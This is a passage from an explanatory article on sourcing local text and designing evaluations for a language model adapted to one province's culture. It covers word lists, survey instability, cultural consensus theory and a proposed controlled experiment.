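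Each description has an agreement score, the share of comments in its group that support it. The score preserves some disagreement. In South Africa, for example, some people were annoyed at having to work out taxes separately from prices and others weren't. But a score based on five commenters is weak evidence about a population. In the test set, 924 of 1,169 descriptions came from groups of 20 comments or fewer.

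Human checkers judged 84.5 per cent of the TikTok descriptions meaningful, so roughly one in six was too generic to be useful. Training Mixtral, a model of that time, on the collection raised its score only from 66.9 to 68.7 on questions made from held-out descriptions. Those descriptions came from the same commenters as the training text, so the test is partly circular, as news-based tests are.

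Social media may be more valuable as a record of informal language. *Enemray* (2026) describes training text for a model of Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect spoken in Mauritania. Stories from social media provide dialogue, colloquial words and people's own spelling, while Mauritanian news provides current events and explanatory prose. Cultural essays, language lessons and poetry make up the rest. The collection has only about 20.9 million tokens, so a developer working with a small language may need every source available.

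### Word lists for comparing regions

Social media posts can also show how regions differ without being used to train a language model. Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation*, measured individualism and collectivism across the United States using 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million users. They wanted an alternative to surveys because the latest round of the World Values Survey had taken four years and reached an average of only 52 people per state.

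The researchers began with words that a cultural psychologist associated with each outlook, such as "duties", "shame" and "loyal" for collectivism. They put "collective" itself on the individualist list, because collectivism favours close relationships over cooperation with strangers. They used software to add words with similar meanings, then counted how often each word was used in each county and removed any whose use didn't rise and fall with the rest of its list.

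The expert's original list of collectivism words had an average correlation of −0.198 with four other measures of collectivism in the 50 states. Adding and removing words raised it to 0.405. The removed words included "community", which the expert had chosen. A developer who picks words by intuition could therefore measure the opposite of what they intend.

The 0.405 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the settings that agreed best with those same four measures. They had too few tweets from 1,095 counties, so they estimated those counties' scores from location and social make-up. They didn't control for income or race, so some of the differences between states may reflect who lives there more than a shared culture.

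Word lists are useful for comparing regions. They might show that people in one state write about duty more than people in another, but not what duties either group thinks people have to their cousins. The developer could apply a similar list to newspapers from several provinces and check whether the resulting ranking of provinces matches a survey's.

### Text that residents write on request

A developer can ask residents about customs that never reach the news. But at 400 words an hour and two tokens a word, residents would need 625,000 hours to write as much as the province's newspaper archive, which contains 500 million tokens.

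Even small amounts of data can help, as a few thousand written instructions did in the Norwegian project. The developer should recruit people from the coast as well as the capital. The developer should also ask them about actual events as well as rules, because someone asked to describe a proper funeral may leave out what usually goes wrong.

Having a model write as though it lived in the province would be cheaper, but the text may not reflect the culture there. Havaldar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 100,000 tweets as residents of four states. The simulated New Yorkers wrote about pizza and bagels, and the simulated Louisianans about crawfish and Mardi Gras, but the tweets' individualism scores didn't follow the pattern in real ones. A current model would write better tweets, but it could still draw only on what people had already written about the place.

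Web search is another inexpensive substitute. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge built from sources in each language instead of translations, found that general web search did not consistently fill the gaps in models' knowledge. It recommends more local training text, combined with retrieval from authoritative local sources. This supports keeping the newspapers for facts and asking residents about norms.

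### Why survey scores are unstable

Whatever source the developer uses, they have to compare the result with something outside that source. Developers usually choose a survey, but *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' survey answers change for trivial reasons.

In one study, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 opinion questions in versions that differed only in format. One version reversed the order of the options, and another asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. A change of format could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

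Removing the neutral option had an even clearer effect. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found such preferences when they forced the model to choose, but it answered "no preference" in every comparison when they allowed that answer.

They also asked the models to answer as people from a particular country would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With a software-optimised prompt, the ratio was still 1.94. Part of this gap may arise because a model gives one answer per question, while a country's average tends to lie near the middle of the scale. Even so, the developer should check whether a survey from the neighbouring province predicts residents' answers better than the adapted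 model does.

Newer models' answers also depend on how the prompt mentions a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and mentioned a country in three different ways. The table shows how much closer each way brought the models' answers to that country's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

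| Wording | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| The model plays a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| The model predicts such a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers improved about ten times as much when it was asked to predict someone's answer as when it was told only where the user was from. If the developer tests the original model with one wording and the adapted model with another, the change in wording could easily have a larger effect than training on ten years of newspapers. The developer should choose several question formats before seeing any results, then test both models on the same questions in each format. Khan and colleagues recommend committing to a plan in advance for the same reason.

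A good score on one subject is also weak evidence about others, so a model that matches the province on religion may still be wrong about family duty. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of surveys of people as well as of models.

### Averages that hide disagreement

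Suppose residents rate a proposed reservoir from 1 to 5. In one province, half choose 1 and half choose 5, while in another everyone chooses 3. The average is 3 in both, so if we compare only averages, a model that always answers 3 gets a perfect score in both provinces, even though nobody in the first holds that opinion.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together and near the centre of almost every scale. A country with moderate views would then seem well represented simply because the model gives moderate answers for every country, so the paper also takes into account how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

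Comparing answers with the full spread of opinion, as Wedgwood and colleagues did, avoids rewarding a model for giving an average that misrepresents residents' views. But no single answer can match a divided population. If residents are split evenly between 1 and 5, any answer on that scale is, on average, two points away from theirs. The developer should therefore compare a model's error with the smallest error that any single answer could achieve.

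### Cultural consensus theory

A more basic problem is that residents may not share one culture for a model to match. Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, uses residents' answers to estimate how far they share a culture, without requiring anyone to know the correct answers beforehand.

The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose three residents, Ana, Ben and Carla, separately answer 200 questions about weddings and funerals. The theory assumes that each person either knows the shared answer or guesses. A person's cultural competence, *d*, is the probability of knowing it. Two people who always guess will match half the time, so the agreement beyond guessing is twice their rate of matching, minus one. If there is one shared set of answers, that figure should equal the product of their competences:

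$$2m_{AB} - 1 = d_A\,d_B$$

If Ana and Ben match on 86 per cent of the questions, Ana and Carla on 81.5 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 78 per cent, the three products are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Ana's competence is then

$$d_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56}} = 0.9$$

and the same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Carla. To estimate the shared answers, a researcher gives more weight to Ana's replies than to Carla's.

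With more people, the researcher can also test whether residents share one culture. If they do, a single pattern should account for most of the agreement among them. If people in the capital serve lamb after funerals and people on the coast serve fish, residents will agree with their neighbours much more than with people in the other place, and a second pattern will appear. A common rule of thumb is that the first pattern should explain at least three times as much as the second. If it doesn't, the developer should treat the capital and the coast separately.

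The number of questions matters when the answers are on a scale and the researcher measures agreement by correlation. Even if everyone answers at random, the first pattern must explain at least 1/(n − 1) of the variation, where n is the number of questions. That minimum is 25 per cent with five questions and 2.5 per cent with 41.

A developer could use this method to test the newspapers before training a model. Someone from another region could read a large sample of the archive and then answer the same questionnaire as the residents. If that reader's competence is close to an average resident's, the newspapers contain the shared answers. If it is much lower, the archive is a poor proxy for those norms, however well a model learns from it.

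### Consensus among people and among models

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, August 2026) applied the theory to language models. It used World Values Survey answers from ten countries on 12 subjects. Ten models answered the same questions as someone from each country would. Each model answered under six wordings, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

The researchers estimated one consensus for the residents and another for the models. They then compared the consensus answers and the share of variation that the first pattern explained in each group. A positive difference in the table means the models agreed with one another more than the residents did. The mixed countries are Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the less mixed ones are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

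| Subject | Matching answers: ethnically mixed countries | Matching answers: less mixed countries | Difference in variation explained: mixed | Difference in variation explained: less mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +16.7 points | +17.6 points |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +22.8 | +12.1 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +20.2 | +15.0 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +13.9 | +8.2 |
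| Ethical values and norms | 34% | 50% | −10.1 | −21.6 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −3.1 | −30.5 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly matched the residents' answers but agreed with one another too strongly. On science and economics, they also agreed with one another, but their answers mostly differed from the residents'. On ethical norms, the subject closest to what our developer wants, they matched at most half of the residents' answers and agreed with one another less than people did.

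Pothugunta and Lalor see the excessive agreement as evidence that models hide human diversity, much like the flattening described earlier. That is likely, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model answered six times, so the 60 sets of answers are much less independent than those of 60 residents.

The well-being result is also less worrying than it looks, because those questions are about how often a family has gone without food, medicine or a safe home in the past year. The answers depend on the family's circumstances, and a person can know a culture well without knowing whether a stranger went hungry. A questionnaire for the province should cover what people there normally do or expect, since the theory is meant for questions whose answers residents could share.

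### An experiment to test the proxy

A sound test of local news would meet four conditions. It would use several outlets from each region, so that one outlet's house style isn't mistaken for regional culture. It would compare the region's news with the same amount of news from another region, to separate the effect of this region's news from that of news in general. It would also compare the region's news with the same amount of non-news text from the same region, to show whether news adds anything that other local writing lacks. Finally, residents would write the test questions without consulting the press.

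The developer could train one copy of a model on four of the province's newspapers, a second on four papers from a neighbouring province with the same language, and a third on the first province's club minutes, letters, local histories and similar texts. Each copy should get the same amount of text, limited by the smallest collection. If the province has only 20 million tokens of non-news text, each copy should get 20 million.

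About 40 residents of each province would then write ten questions each, covering all four targets. Other residents would answer them, and consensus theory would show which questions have a shared answer. For the rest, a good model should describe the disagreement. It would also help to ask the same question about both provinces wherever the right answers differ, because a model can be right about one place while giving the same answer for everywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues used such pairs in their MAPLE study. On 1,700 pairs, their three-billion-weight model shifted towards the right answer for both places only 24.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent for one trained without place labels.

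Let $S_{A,B}$ be the score of the copy trained on province A's news on the test from province B. The average advantage of a province's own news is

$$G = \frac{(S_{A,A} - S_{B,A}) + (S_{B,B} - S_{A,B})}{2}$$

Suppose the copy trained on A scores 62 per cent on A's test and 55 on B's, and the copy trained on B scores 56 on A's and 61 on B's. Each copy then leads by 6 points on its own region's test, so *G* is 6 points. An easier test cannot produce this result, because it raises both copies' scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A generally better copy cannot produce it either, because it raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount. With 400 questions per test and scores near 50 per cent, chance could move *G* by about 5 points either way, so a much smaller test would be of little use. If the third copy also scores 62 per cent on A's test, the advantage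 does not depend on news, because local writing of another kind works just as well.

Existing studies meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Met by | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Several outlets per region | Mukherjee and colleagues | Ma and colleagues, for the United States and four states only |
| Equal amount of news from elsewhere | Mukherjee and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | |
| Non-news text from the same region | de la Rosa and colleagues, with books | Waight and colleagues, with Chinese web pages |
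| Test written by residents without the press | None | *Common to Whom?*, with residents' answers but no training; Almeida Carneiro and colleagues, with official documents but questions by a model |

The first condition is easy to miss. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) tested a measure of American and British English on 750 passages from HuffPost and 750 from the BBC, and acknowledges that the two outlets differ in style and subject matter. A second outlet from each country would have helped to separate national differences from differences between the outlets.

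The Norwegian study comes closest to a fair comparison between news and other local text, but it covers a whole country. Mukherjee and colleagues have the best controls for region, although their regions are continents and their questions come from news. They could add a test written by residents without training new models.
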